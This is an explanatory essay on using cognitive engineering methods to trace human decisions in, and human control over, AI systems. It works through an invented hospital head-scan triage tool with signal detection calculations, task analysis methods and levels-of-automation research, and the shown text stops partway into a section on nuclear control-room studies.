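# Cognitive engineering as a way to assess human design and control of AI systems

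## What cognitive engineering studies

Cognitive engineering is the study and design of human-machine systems based on how people perceive, reason, decide and act at work. It developed in the 1970s and 1980s around nuclear plants, aircraft and the spread of computers, as machines took over routine work and left people to supervise them. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now divide work similarly. Engineers build a system that produces a diagnosis or recommendation, and someone else has the job of checking it. The methods of cognitive engineering can therefore help establish what people contributed to an AI system, both when they designed it and while it ran.

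### Misread tools and control rooms

The psychologist Donald Norman gave the field its name. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) described it as a type of applied cognitive science, and much of the chapter is about why people misread the tools they use. One example is Norman's own refrigerator, which had a freezer, a fresh-food compartment and two controls labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". An owner would expect each control to set the temperature of one compartment, but the controls interacted. Norman suspected that the machine had a single cooling mechanism and a single thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. The instruction plate explained none of this. The temperature also took 24 hours to settle, by which time the owner could easily have forgotten the last adjustment.

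Norman's general account starts from a mismatch between people's goals ("keep the milk colder") and a machine's physical states and controls. The "gulf of execution" is the distance between the goal and the actions the machine allows, and the "gulf of evaluation" is the distance between what the machine displays and what the person wants to know. Norman called the designer's conception of how the machine works the design model. Users never see this model, so they build their own from the knobs, displays and manuals, and theirs may be wrong. On this account, a user's mistake is often evidence about the design.

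Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish nuclear laboratory Risø, had reached a similar view earlier by reading accident reports. In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (1969), he reviewed 29 serious accidents at reactors, chemical plants for radioactive material and similar sites. Roughly three quarters began with something a person did wrong, but simple slips mattered in only three accidents. Most of the accidents started during unusual work such as maintenance, experiments or first operation. In nearly all of them, Rasmussen judged, the operators had trouble identifying the actual state of the plant, but could have chosen the right action and carried it out if they had known it. He admitted that so few cases, all complicated, allowed only general conclusions based on subjective judgement. The Risø group gathered much more material. *Cognitive engineering research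 at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) counts over 645 human error reports from the nuclear and aviation industries, along with two field studies of professionals at work.

Designers could not simply remove the operator, because they cannot foresee every condition a plant will get into, and safety sometimes depends on a person who can improvise. The same flexibility makes that person hard to predict. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, quotes a 1976 report by Rasmussen and a colleague that called the human element "the imp of the system". By 1983 Rasmussen had classified operators' behaviour as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. Operators do most routine work by trained habit and handle familiar problems with stored rules. They have to reason from how the plant works only when a situation is unfamiliar, and a display designed for normal running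 helps them least then.

The designer of a computer aid therefore has to predict which decision strategy the operator will use, according to a 1986 book by Rasmussen that *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (Flach, 2017) quotes at length. If the prediction is wrong, the operator may do worse with the aid than with the older equipment.

### People and machines as one system

In a 1983 paper, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that researchers stop analysing the person and the machine separately. The paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. Operators work with a model of the machine, and designers build some image of the operator into every machine. The designer's task is to make that image fit how real operators think.

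Their later books call people and machines that do mental work together a joint cognitive system. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter counts a person alone as a cognitive system, and a person using a tool or a group of two or more people as a joint one. The analyst sets the system's boundary according to the purposes of the system and the study, and must state where it lies. In *Understanding Cognitive Work*, Sanderson (2017) explains that people, their tools and the demands of the outside world shape one another, so an analyst cannot examine each alone and add up the results. For example, an office worker's performance without their calculator and reminder notes reveals little about how the office runs.

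Hollnagel and Woods called their approach "cognitive systems engineering", which differs from Norman's cognitive engineering in emphasis. Norman's approach applies what scientists know about the mind to the design of machines, while cognitive systems engineering studies and designs people and machines together as one system. Wilson, Helton and Wiggins (2013), in *Cognitive Engineering*, note that some writers use the two names interchangeably, and they doubt that either field is as new as its advocates suppose. Nineteenth-century astronomers were already measuring one another's reaction times to correct their observations. Wilson and colleagues suspect that cognitive engineering is part of human factors, the broader study of how people work with equipment. From here on, "cognitive engineering" refers to both approaches.

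Cognitive engineers usually watch skilled people at work, interview them or have them think aloud, look for patterns, and then change a design or a training programme and test the change. Wilson and colleagues cite a US Army project in which researchers modelled what soldiers who were unusually good at finding landmines knew and did, and built new training on the models. Detection rates rose from 5% to 95%. Few results are that clear, and Wilson and colleagues concede in the same review that practitioners often have difficulty quantifying what their methods achieve.

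### Control

Control, as used here, has three parts. Influence is the ability to change what a system does, transparency is the ability to understand what it is doing, and predictability is the ability to anticipate what it will do next. Norman's refrigerator gave its owner influence, since turning either knob changed the temperatures, but very little transparency or predictability. Most of Rasmussen's operators had the means to act but lacked an accurate picture of the plant, which researchers now call situation awareness. The reverse also happens, as when someone can follow a process on a screen but has no way to stop it.

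More automation can weaken a person's control even when the machine performs well. Norman warned of "overautomation", in which a powerful system turns its user into a passive observer. He also warned that a system that does too little leaves the user with so much translating between goals and controls that they again feel out of control. Designers therefore face risks on both sides when they choose a level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does and how much say the person keeps.

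*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, sets out practical conditions for control. People who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping or limiting the activity. Someone may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of providing the service afterwards. The analysis concludes that control is a property of the wider arrangement of people, technology and procedures, and that placing a person in the chain of decisions does not establish it. Hollnagel and Woods's choice of unit leads to the same conclusion.

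### A hospital case

The following case applies these ideas. It and all its figures are invented, but its roles follow a diagnostic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight of AI.

A hospital takes 1,000 CT scans of the head each month, and 100 of them show fresh bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool scores every scan for signs of bleeding and outlines any suspicious region. If the score reaches a cut-off, the tool flags the scan and moves it to the top of the reading list. A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not, and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist later audits a sample of these decisions, using software that records diagnoses and picks out possible errors. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool's accuracy from month to month, because it may decline, for example when the hospital buys new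 scanners. The developer, the company that built the tool, chose the cut-off. The hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the tool), accepted the cut-off at installation and can still change it.

Human oversight means that assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. The senior radiologist and the safety officer are overseers. The radiologist who uses the tool is also an overseer when correcting its output, which Gaube and colleagues would class as real-time oversight. The three work on different timescales. The radiologist can still help the patient whose scan is on the screen, but an audit a week later can usually protect only future patients.

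### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Studying people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, helps explain how they perform. But a review board can question only the people, and it needs to know what each of them was responsible for. The case distinguishes several ideas that everyday speech treats as one.

A person has authority when an organisation assigns them a task and gives them the power to carry it out. The radiologist, unlike the safety officer, has the authority to decide on a patient's treatment. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions shaped an outcome, so a radiologist who finds a bleed that the tool missed has a large share of the causal responsibility for the treatment that follows. Legal responsibility is what the law assigns to a person or organisation. A court might order the hospital to compensate a patient for a missed bleed even though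 no manager saw the scan. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. An engineer who knew that the tool missed small bleeds and said nothing would deserve blame whether or not a court heard of it.

Accountability is a relationship between people. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. The radiologist is accountable to the hospital's review board, for example, if they have to explain a missed bleed to the board and the board can restrict their work. A person can be accountable in this way for an outcome they did little to cause.

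Researchers disagree about how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, objects to equating responsibility with control, because that standard presupposes someone who can always intervene knowingly and with full awareness of the situation. Its alternative test is whether the organisation and its technology keep people able to respond, for instance through displays that show evidence against the machine's output and records of the reasons available at the time. In the radiologist's case, both positions lead to much the same inquiry, since someone has to find out what was on the screen and whether there was time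 to use it.

### Sensitivity and cut-off

Both the tool and the radiologist must distinguish scans with bleeding from scans without it, and both can miss a bleed or raise a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes such judgements with two quantities. Scans with bleeding tend to score higher than clear ones, but the scores overlap because a small bleed may barely show and a harmless calcium deposit can resemble a bleed.

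```
   o = scans without bleeding    x = scans with bleeding

                ooooo    |    xxxxx
              oo     oo  |  xx     xx
            oo         oo|xx         xx
          oo            x|o            xx
        oo            xx | oo            xx
      oo            xx   |   oo            xx
  oooo          xxxx     |     oooo          xxxx
-------------------------+-------------------------
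     not flagged      cut-off       flagged
```

Each curve shows how scores spread within one group, with low scores on the left. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

d′ = (average score with bleeding − average score without bleeding) ÷ standard deviation

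This simple form assumes that both curves are equally wide. Doctors use the word "sensitivity" differently, for the share of real cases that a test catches. The cut-off, shown as the vertical line in the sketch, is the amount of evidence at which the tool's or person's answer changes from no to yes. Bleeding scans to its left are misses, and clear scans to its right are false alarms.

Suppose the hospital's tool has a d′ of 2, with the average clear scan at 0, the average bleeding scan at 2, and the cut-off halfway between them, at 1. The tool then flags about 84 of the month's 100 bleeds and misses about 16. It also flags about 143 of the 900 clear scans, so most of its flags are wrong, because clear scans are so much more common. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would leave d′ at 2 but cut the misses to about 7 and raise the false alarms to about 278.

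An analyst who cannot see the curves can calculate d′ from the hit and false-alarm rates, using d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Hit and false-alarm rates of 84% and 16% correspond to about +1 and −1, which gives a d′ of 2 again. The same calculation works for a radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates.

Raising d′ requires a better tool or better images. People can move the cut-off without either, but they have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bleed, which no property of the tool determines.

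One patient's bleed scores 0.8, so the tool raises no flag and the scan stays in the ordinary queue. Cognitive engineers use their methods to examine what people decided before such a case and what they could still change while the system ran. Here, people had set the cut-off at 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would have sent the scan to the top of the list. While the system ran, the radiologist could still open the scan and find the bleed, provided they reached it soon enough.

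## Finding the human decisions built into an AI system

Somebody set the hospital tool's cut-off at 1 before the tool scored its first scan there. The number is easy to find in the software's settings, but an analyst who wants to know what people contributed also has to find out who chose it, what else they considered and what they expected it to do. Two families of cognitive engineering methods help with this. Cognitive task analysis draws out how particular people made their decisions, and cognitive work analysis maps the options they had.

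### Asking people how they decided

Cognitive task analysis covers interviews, observation and related techniques that bring out the knowledge and strategies experts use to make judgments and decisions. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians made decisions. Researchers interviewed people in 73 of the studies and observed them in 27. The most common technique was the critical decision method.

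In a critical decision interview, a person recounts a difficult incident from their own experience. The interviewer usually goes over the story several times, first to get the outline, then to establish the order of events and mark the points where the person could have acted differently. The interviewer then asks what the person noticed and knew at each point, and finally asks how different facts would have changed the decision. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* describes such interviews with heart specialists and emergency doctors who treat children born with heart defects. To design a decision-support tool, the researchers wanted to know which signs the specialists used that the emergency doctors might miss.

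An analyst could interview a designer in the same way. The engineer who proposed the cut-off of 1 might describe the week of the decision, the test results the team had seen and any lower value that somebody suggested. The analyst could also ask a "what if" question, such as whether the engineer would have chosen differently for a hospital with twice as many radiologists. An answer like "we always start halfway between the averages" would suggest that nobody had weighed missed bleeds against false alarms.

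However, interviews leave out a lot. Swaby and colleagues report that experts describing a task aloud may omit up to 70% of its steps and decisions. A designer interviewed after an accident also has reasons to remember the choice as careful. The analyst therefore needs documents from when the choice was made, such as test reports, meeting notes and the software's version history. It is also unclear how well the method would work with AI developers. All the studies in the review concerned clinicians, and 64 of the 80 dealt with routine or typical events, whereas a team may choose a default cut-off only once in a product's life.

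For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, using questions influenced by cognitive task analysis. Only three participants explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the systems worked, though the researchers had expected everyone to want them. Eleven wanted to know about the data, or to see what the system did with further examples. Many had looked for someone who could explain the system, and one had learned to bypass the sales staff and sit beside the developer. The counts are rough, because the interviews averaged only 23 minutes and the participants came through the researchers' own contacts. Still, the interviews suggest that developers will know some of what an analyst needs that isn't in the documentation.

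### Mapping the options

An analyst can learn from an interview what someone decided, but to judge how much of a choice it was, the analyst also has to know what else the person could have done. Rasmussen and his colleagues developed cognitive work analysis to describe the limits within which people work, and Kim Vicente's 1999 version has five phases. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) sets out what the analyst identifies in each phase. The right-hand column applies the phases to the hospital case.

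| Phase | What the analyst identifies | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Purposes, values and priorities, functions and physical resources | Why the hospital runs the tool and what equipment it has |
| Control task analysis | The activity that the work requires | Sorting scans by urgency, making a diagnosis |
| Strategies analysis | Ways of carrying out that activity | Reading scans by score, or in order of arrival |
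| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who can do the work and how they can share it | Whether the developer or the hospital sets the cut-off |
| Worker competencies analysis | Perceptual and mental abilities that the work demands | Recognising a small bleed, knowing what the tool tends to miss |

More conventional task analysis describes the sequences of actions people usually follow. Naikar and colleagues use the example of a home to explain how work domain analysis differs. An observer may see the residents come in through the front door but never learn how they get in when they forget their keys. A list of the doors and windows covers both situations. At the hospital, a task analysis would describe the radiologist working down the tool's list. A work domain analysis would also include the unflagged scans in the ordinary queue, which the radiologist could have opened at any time.

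The first three phases leave open whether a person or a machine does the work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), a later paper by Naikar and co-authors, considers this an advantage when analysing AI systems, because analysts have had few chances to watch people work with new AI technologies, and a description of current practice goes out of date once a new tool changes that practice. The fourth phase brings in the actors, and the paper allows an analyst to count a machine's original designers among them, since their actions also shape how the system performs. One analysis can then cover both the engineer who set the cut-off and the radiologist who reads the scan.

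The evidence for using the framework in this way is thin. According to the same paper, engineers have used parts of it to specify requirements for automation and to design teams for military surveillance aircraft, but nobody had yet demonstrated it on the kind of system the paper proposes, in which humans and AI reorganise their work as conditions change. The paper also acknowledges the effort involved in analysing a whole organisation instead of one person and one machine. Cognitive work analysis is primarily a method for designing systems, so using it to recover past decisions goes beyond its usual purpose.

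### The abstraction hierarchy

The first phase produces an abstraction hierarchy, which describes one workplace at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* puts the levels as questions about an intensive care unit: why it exists, how anyone knows that it is achieving its purposes, what functions this requires, what its resources can do, and what those resources are. A simplified hierarchy for the head-scan tool might look like this:

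```
 why?   FUNCTIONAL PURPOSES
  ^       early treatment of bleeding inside the skull;
  |       compliance with medical-device and privacy law
  |
  |     VALUES AND PRIORITY MEASURES
  |       few missed bleeds; few false alarms;
  |       short wait before someone reads an urgent scan
  |
  |     PURPOSE-RELATED FUNCTIONS
  |       detection of bleeding; ordering of the reading list;
  |       diagnosis; monitoring of the tool's accuracy
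  |
  |     OBJECT-RELATED PROCESSES
  |       scoring of images; comparison of score with cut-off;
  |       display of flags and outlines
  v
 how?   PHYSICAL OBJECTS
          scanners; stored images; trained model;
          cut-off setting; screens
```

To build a hierarchy, analysts sort specific remarks into general categories. In Naikar and colleagues' example of a home, someone boils pasta in a pot because it is quick. Boiling pasta is an instance of cooking, which is a function. The pot is a physical object, and saving time is a value. A radiologist might say, "I opened that scan first because it had a flag." The analyst categorizes this as ordering the reading list, then asks why the order matters and how the software produces it. Beginners often add detail from one level to the next when they should change the kind of description. They might put "detection of bleeding" on one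 level and "detection of small bleeds" on the next, although both describe the same function.

For any entry, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means. The software compares scores with the cut-off setting to order the reading list. That order affects how many bleeding patients wait too long and how often false alarms are placed ahead of other cases. Both matter because the hospital wants to treat bleeding early.

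At the second level, the aim of missing few bleeds conflicts with the aim of raising few false alarms. Naikar and colleagues note that a workplace's objectives often conflict in this way. The tool uses a single cut-off, so someone settled the conflict, perhaps without noticing it. A hierarchy can therefore help an analyst find where people had to make decisions, but the analyst still needs interviews and documents to learn who made them and why.

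Obolonkova's (2025) master's thesis, *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, built a hierarchy of this kind for an AI model. Obolonkova trained the language model BERT to predict people's occupations from text, then linked the model's features and coefficients to purposes such as fairness. Some occupations had very unequal numbers of men and women in the training data, and for some of these the model performed notably worse for one gender. The hierarchy connects a statistic like this to the purpose it threatens and gives an analyst a reason to ask who assembled the data.

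### From labels to a trained model

The first of the main design choices is what counts as a correct answer. Developers train a tool like the hospital's on scans labelled "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and later measure its accuracy against more labelled scans. They might base each label on one radiologist's reading, the majority view of three, or a follow-up scan. The developer's medical advisers write the definition, and hired radiologists apply it to each scan. There should then be written labelling instructions and, if the developer kept them, the individual readings. If only the final labels survive, a scan that split the radiologists two to one looks the same as one on which they all agreed.

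Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) found in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that labels can cause trouble long after training. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, observing how its managers, mostly practising radiologists, assessed five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy but disappointed the managers in trials. The managers came to realise that the labels, which came from qualified experts, hid how uncertain the experts' knowledge was. One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand. Hospitals use different reference atlases for this, and the same radiologist may give different answers on different occasions, but the tool returned a single age in years and months. For mammograms, a biopsy or a patient's later records can provide a firmer answer, so developers in that field can choose between quick labels and better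 ones.

The next choice is which data to use. The developer's data team selects the scans from those hospitals will share, and should leave a list of its sources and exclusion rules. Exclusions deserve a close look because a team might drop blurred scans that are hard to label, and some scans blur because the patient was too confused or ill to lie still. The hospital also makes a decision about data when it uses the tool with its own scanners and patients, which may differ from those in the training set. If the hospital ran a local trial, that would be the record of this decision.

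During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, and engineers decide how to calculate that penalty. If every scan counts equally and large bleeds outnumber small ones, getting the large ones right reduces the total penalty more. The engineers can set a larger penalty for errors on small bleeds. They also choose which of several trained versions to release. One engineer may make these decisions in an afternoon without a meeting. The code and its version history then show exactly what changed and when, but often not why.

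Regulation can also preserve evidence. When Lebovitz and colleagues did their study, developers in the United States submitted a "frozen" version of a model for approval, and had to seek approval again for any improvement. An analyst who obtains the frozen version can rerun it on the scan in question. A model that kept learning after installation would be harder to examine, because the version that scored the scan might no longer exist.

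### Where the cut-off sits

In the hospital case, the developer chose the cut-off and the hospital accepted it. There is a standard formula for the best choice, which Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give for a person who decides without help. It applies equally to a tool that sorts scans on its own:

optimal ratio = ((1 − P) ÷ P) × (V_TN − V_FP) ÷ (V_TP − V_FN)

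P is the share of scans that show bleeding. Each V is the value someone places on one kind of outcome: a clear scan left unflagged (TN, a true negative), a false alarm (FP), a bleed caught (TP) or a bleed missed (FN). The formula gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score must be among scans with bleeding than among clear ones before the tool should flag a scan with that score.

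Flagging a scan is worthwhile when the chance of bleeding times the benefit of catching it, V_TP − V_FN, exceeds the chance of no bleeding times the value lost to a false alarm, V_TN − V_FP. Given the score, the odds of bleeding equal the odds before anyone saw the scan, P ÷ (1 − P), times the likelihood ratio. Solving for the likelihood ratio at which the two products are equal gives the formula.

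Suppose the developer releases an improved version of the tool with a d′ of 2.3. The hospital still scans 1,000 heads a month, 100 of which show bleeding, so (1 − P) ÷ P is 9. Correct answers have a value of 0 and a false alarm has a value of −1. The optimal ratio is 9 × 1 ÷ 20, or 0.45, if a miss has a value of −20, and 9 × 1 ÷ 5, or 1.8, if a miss has a value of −5. With the average clear scan at 0 and the average bleeding scan at 2.3, the matching score is d′ ÷ 2 + ln(ratio) ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

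| Value of a miss | Optimal ratio | Cut-off score | Missed bleeds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | about 7 | about 190 |
| −5 | 1.8 | 1.41 | about 19 | about 72 |

Both rows use the same model. The 12 extra missed bleeds, and the 118 false alarms the hospital avoids in exchange, result from someone's judgement about how bad a miss is. The usual measure of accuracy, the "area under the curve", would not reveal this difference because it summarises a tool's performance across all possible cut-offs. For this tool it is about 0.95 in both rows. Lebovitz and colleagues describe how developers, researchers and journalists rely on this measure.

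An analyst can also use the formula to work out how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for a given cut-off to be optimal. The hospital's original tool had a d′ of 2 and a cut-off of 1, halfway between the two averages, where the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. With one scan in ten showing bleeding, that setting is optimal only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would imply a miss about 24 times as bad. The settings file will contain the cut-off but probably not the ratio it implies. The calculation cannot establish that anyone believed a miss was nine times as bad, but the analyst can ask the engineer and the hospital manager who signed the contract about that specific figure.

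The share of scans with bleeding can also be a source of error, because developers often test a tool on a collection with a much higher share of positive cases than a hospital sees. Suppose the engineers valued a miss at −20 but tuned the improved tool on a collection in which half the scans showed bleeding. The formula would then give a ratio of 0.05. At the hospital, the tool would miss about one bleed a month and raise about 500 false alarms, more than anyone had wanted. An analyst would need the test report to tell this mistake apart from a deliberate decision to be very cautious.

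The harm from a miss by this tool is less clear, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If the radiologist reads unflagged scans just as carefully, a miss causes a delay, and a value nearer −5 might be defensible. If the missing flag makes the radiologist less careful, a miss can lead to a missed diagnosis.

The developer's choice also affects how the radiologist should read scans. Douer and Meyer explain that someone with a reliable aid should accept weaker evidence of a problem after an alarm and demand stronger evidence when there is no alarm. The right size of this shift depends on the aid's cut-off. In the first row of the table, about 33% of flagged scans show bleeding, and in the second about 53%. A radiologist who does not know which setting is in use cannot adjust correctly.

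### What the user sees and may override

The developer's interface designers and the hospital staff who connect the tool to the reading software decide how much of the tool's score to show. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* lists the forms that output can take, including probabilities, outlines of a region, the coordinates of an abnormality and signals that move a patient up the queue. The hospital's tool provides only flags and outlines, so the patient whose bleed scored 0.8 looked the same on the list as a patient who scored 0. Showing the scores would have revealed that the first patient came close to being flagged. Specifications and screenshots record the decision, but an analyst needs the ones from the right date, because an update can change the screen.

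Even a full display would usually omit how the neural networks in most image-analysis tools reached a result, which makes it harder for a radiologist to decide when to overrule them. By contrast, a doctor can quickly check prompts from rule-based software against medical knowledge, and physicians override its warnings about half the time, according to one expert's estimate in Knowable Magazine.

The last choice is what the user may override. The hospital's radiologist can disagree with a flag on any single scan, but only the hospital can change the cut-off for all scans. The developer decides which controls exist, and hospital managers decide who may use them and whether a radiologist must give a reason for disagreeing with the tool. These decisions are recorded in access settings and written procedures. A log of overrides, if someone decided to keep one, might also show that radiologists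 had been finding small unflagged bleeds for months but could not change the setting that delayed those scans.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

An analyst can trace every human choice, from labels to overrides, and still fail to explain what a tool did. Engineers choose the data and the penalty, but the training process sets the model's internal numbers. Douer and Meyer point out that both developers and users may be unable to fully control or predict machine-learning systems, because the systems' inner structure can be opaque and their results are sometimes odd.

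Suppose the developer's training scans came partly from portable scanners, which hospitals wheel to the beds of the sickest patients. Bleeding would be more common in those images, and the model might learn to raise the score for any image with the grain typical of a portable scanner. It would then give the same bleed a lower score on an ordinary scanner. The fault would come from the combination of the teams' decisions, since the data team had good reason to include the portable scans, the radiologists labelled them correctly and the engineers used a standard penalty.

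One response is that the developer did decide to release the tool without comparing its accuracy across types of scanner. This is convincing if engineers already knew that models pick up on scanner differences, because the test would then have been obvious. It is weaker for a pattern that nobody had thought of, since a model could learn countless accidental patterns and no team can test for all of them. An analyst can therefore look for what the developer knew at the time, which tests it ran and which warnings it received. These facts are relevant to whether it is fair to hold developers accountable for behaviour they did not control, and to any legal claim against them.

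Human decisions are even harder to trace in general-purpose models. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that some models perform well on tasks they were not specifically trained for. If a hospital used such a model to sort head scans, there might be no labelling instructions for bleeding and no penalty for missing it. The analyst could examine the hospital's written instructions to the model and any trial the hospital ran before relying on the answers. But if the model tended to miss a certain kind of bleed, that tendency might not correspond to any decision by the hospital or the developer.

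## Describing how much a person is involved

A hospital can truthfully tell its patients that a radiologist is "in the loop" whether the radiologist studies each scan for ten minutes or clicks "agree" after two seconds. Cognitive engineers have several ways to describe more precisely how people and machines divide work, but they disagree about whether any of these descriptions can predict how well the people will perform.

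### Ten levels of automation

Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. *Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, someone has to divide the tasks. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published one of the earliest aids for this, a list of what people do better and what machines do better. The list works best when each task can go wholly to one side. It is less useful for the head scans, where the radiologist and the tool both check the same image for bleeding.

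Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a graded scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases its ten levels as later researchers usually give them, and applies each to the decision of which scan the radiologist should read next.

| Level | What the machine does | Choosing the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The radiologist picks from the queue unaided |
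| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every waiting scan |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software picks out a few scans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software suggests one scan |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Software opens the scan after the radiologist clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Software opens the scan unless the radiologist objects within ten seconds |
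| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Software opens the scan and shows a notice that it changed the order |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The notice appears only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The notice appears only when the software's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Software opens scans in its own order, and the radiologist cannot change it |

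A level on this scale means little until the analyst names the decision it refers to, which makes the hospital's tool hard to place. If the decision is which scan to open first, the tool resembles level 3, because it moves about 227 of the month's 1,000 scans to the top of the list but the radiologist may still choose any scan. If the decision is how to order the list, the tool is at level 7, because it makes the decision, carries it out and then displays the flags. For the choice of treatment, it is at level 1 because it offers nothing.

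### Four stages of work

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a different level of automation at each stage.

The head-scan tool does a great deal at the first two stages. It receives every scan automatically and directs the radiologist's attention by reordering the list. It also analyses each image, compares the score with the cut-off and outlines suspicious regions, although the radiologist then analyses the image separately. At the third and fourth stages, the tool has no role in the patient's treatment. The radiologist chooses the treatment and other staff carry it out. Adding a feature that recommended calling a surgeon would extend automation to the third stage.

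Researchers combine stages and levels into a "degree of automation". All else being equal, a system has a higher degree if it automates some stage at a higher level or extends automation to a later stage. The version that recommends calling a surgeon would therefore rank above the present tool. Some systems cannot be ranked against each other. A rival product might analyse images less thoroughly but recommend treatments, and there is no common unit for comparing those two differences.

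The stages can also reveal automation that the designers did not intend. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often automate a person's analysis when they should support it, and that the person may become a passive supervisor. The tool's outlines carry this risk because a radiologist who sees an outline before looking at the rest of the image may check the marked region and search less carefully elsewhere. The hospital would still have formally assigned the diagnosis to the radiologist.

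### The lumberjack effect

These scales would be more useful to designers if a system's degree of automation predicted how people would perform with it. Many researchers believe it does. They describe a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They expect more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but to make performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. A highly automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate than a simple one would, but its errors should do more damage.

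Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by result, and gave tied ranks to conditions whose results did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is:

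τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions to compare. If performance was better in the more automated condition for two pairs and worse for one, τ would be (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. τ is +1 if performance rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
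|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence was strongest for the gain in routine performance (p < 0.001). The loss after a breakdown was also statistically significant (p = 0.03), the loss of awareness was barely significant, and the fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. All these figures describe the direction of an effect and how consistently it appeared. A hospital could not use a τ of −0.34 to work out whether its staff would need two extra seconds or two extra minutes after a breakdown.

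The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation of the first two stages with automation that also helped to choose actions. Their τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, so they advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and acting wherever a takeover might matter. That would be a reason for the hospital to hesitate over a feature that recommends calling a surgeon. However, the −0.90 should be treated with caution because it comes from very few studies, as at least two of the six experiments didn't measure performance after a breakdown.

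### The nuclear control-room studies

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the effect applies to skilled work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Among those four, more automation improved routine performance in one experiment, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect. But small experiments easily miss real effects, and one of these had only six participants.

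Jamieson and Skraaning also went back to data from nuclear control-room simulators. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes four studies, the first two of which were exploratory.

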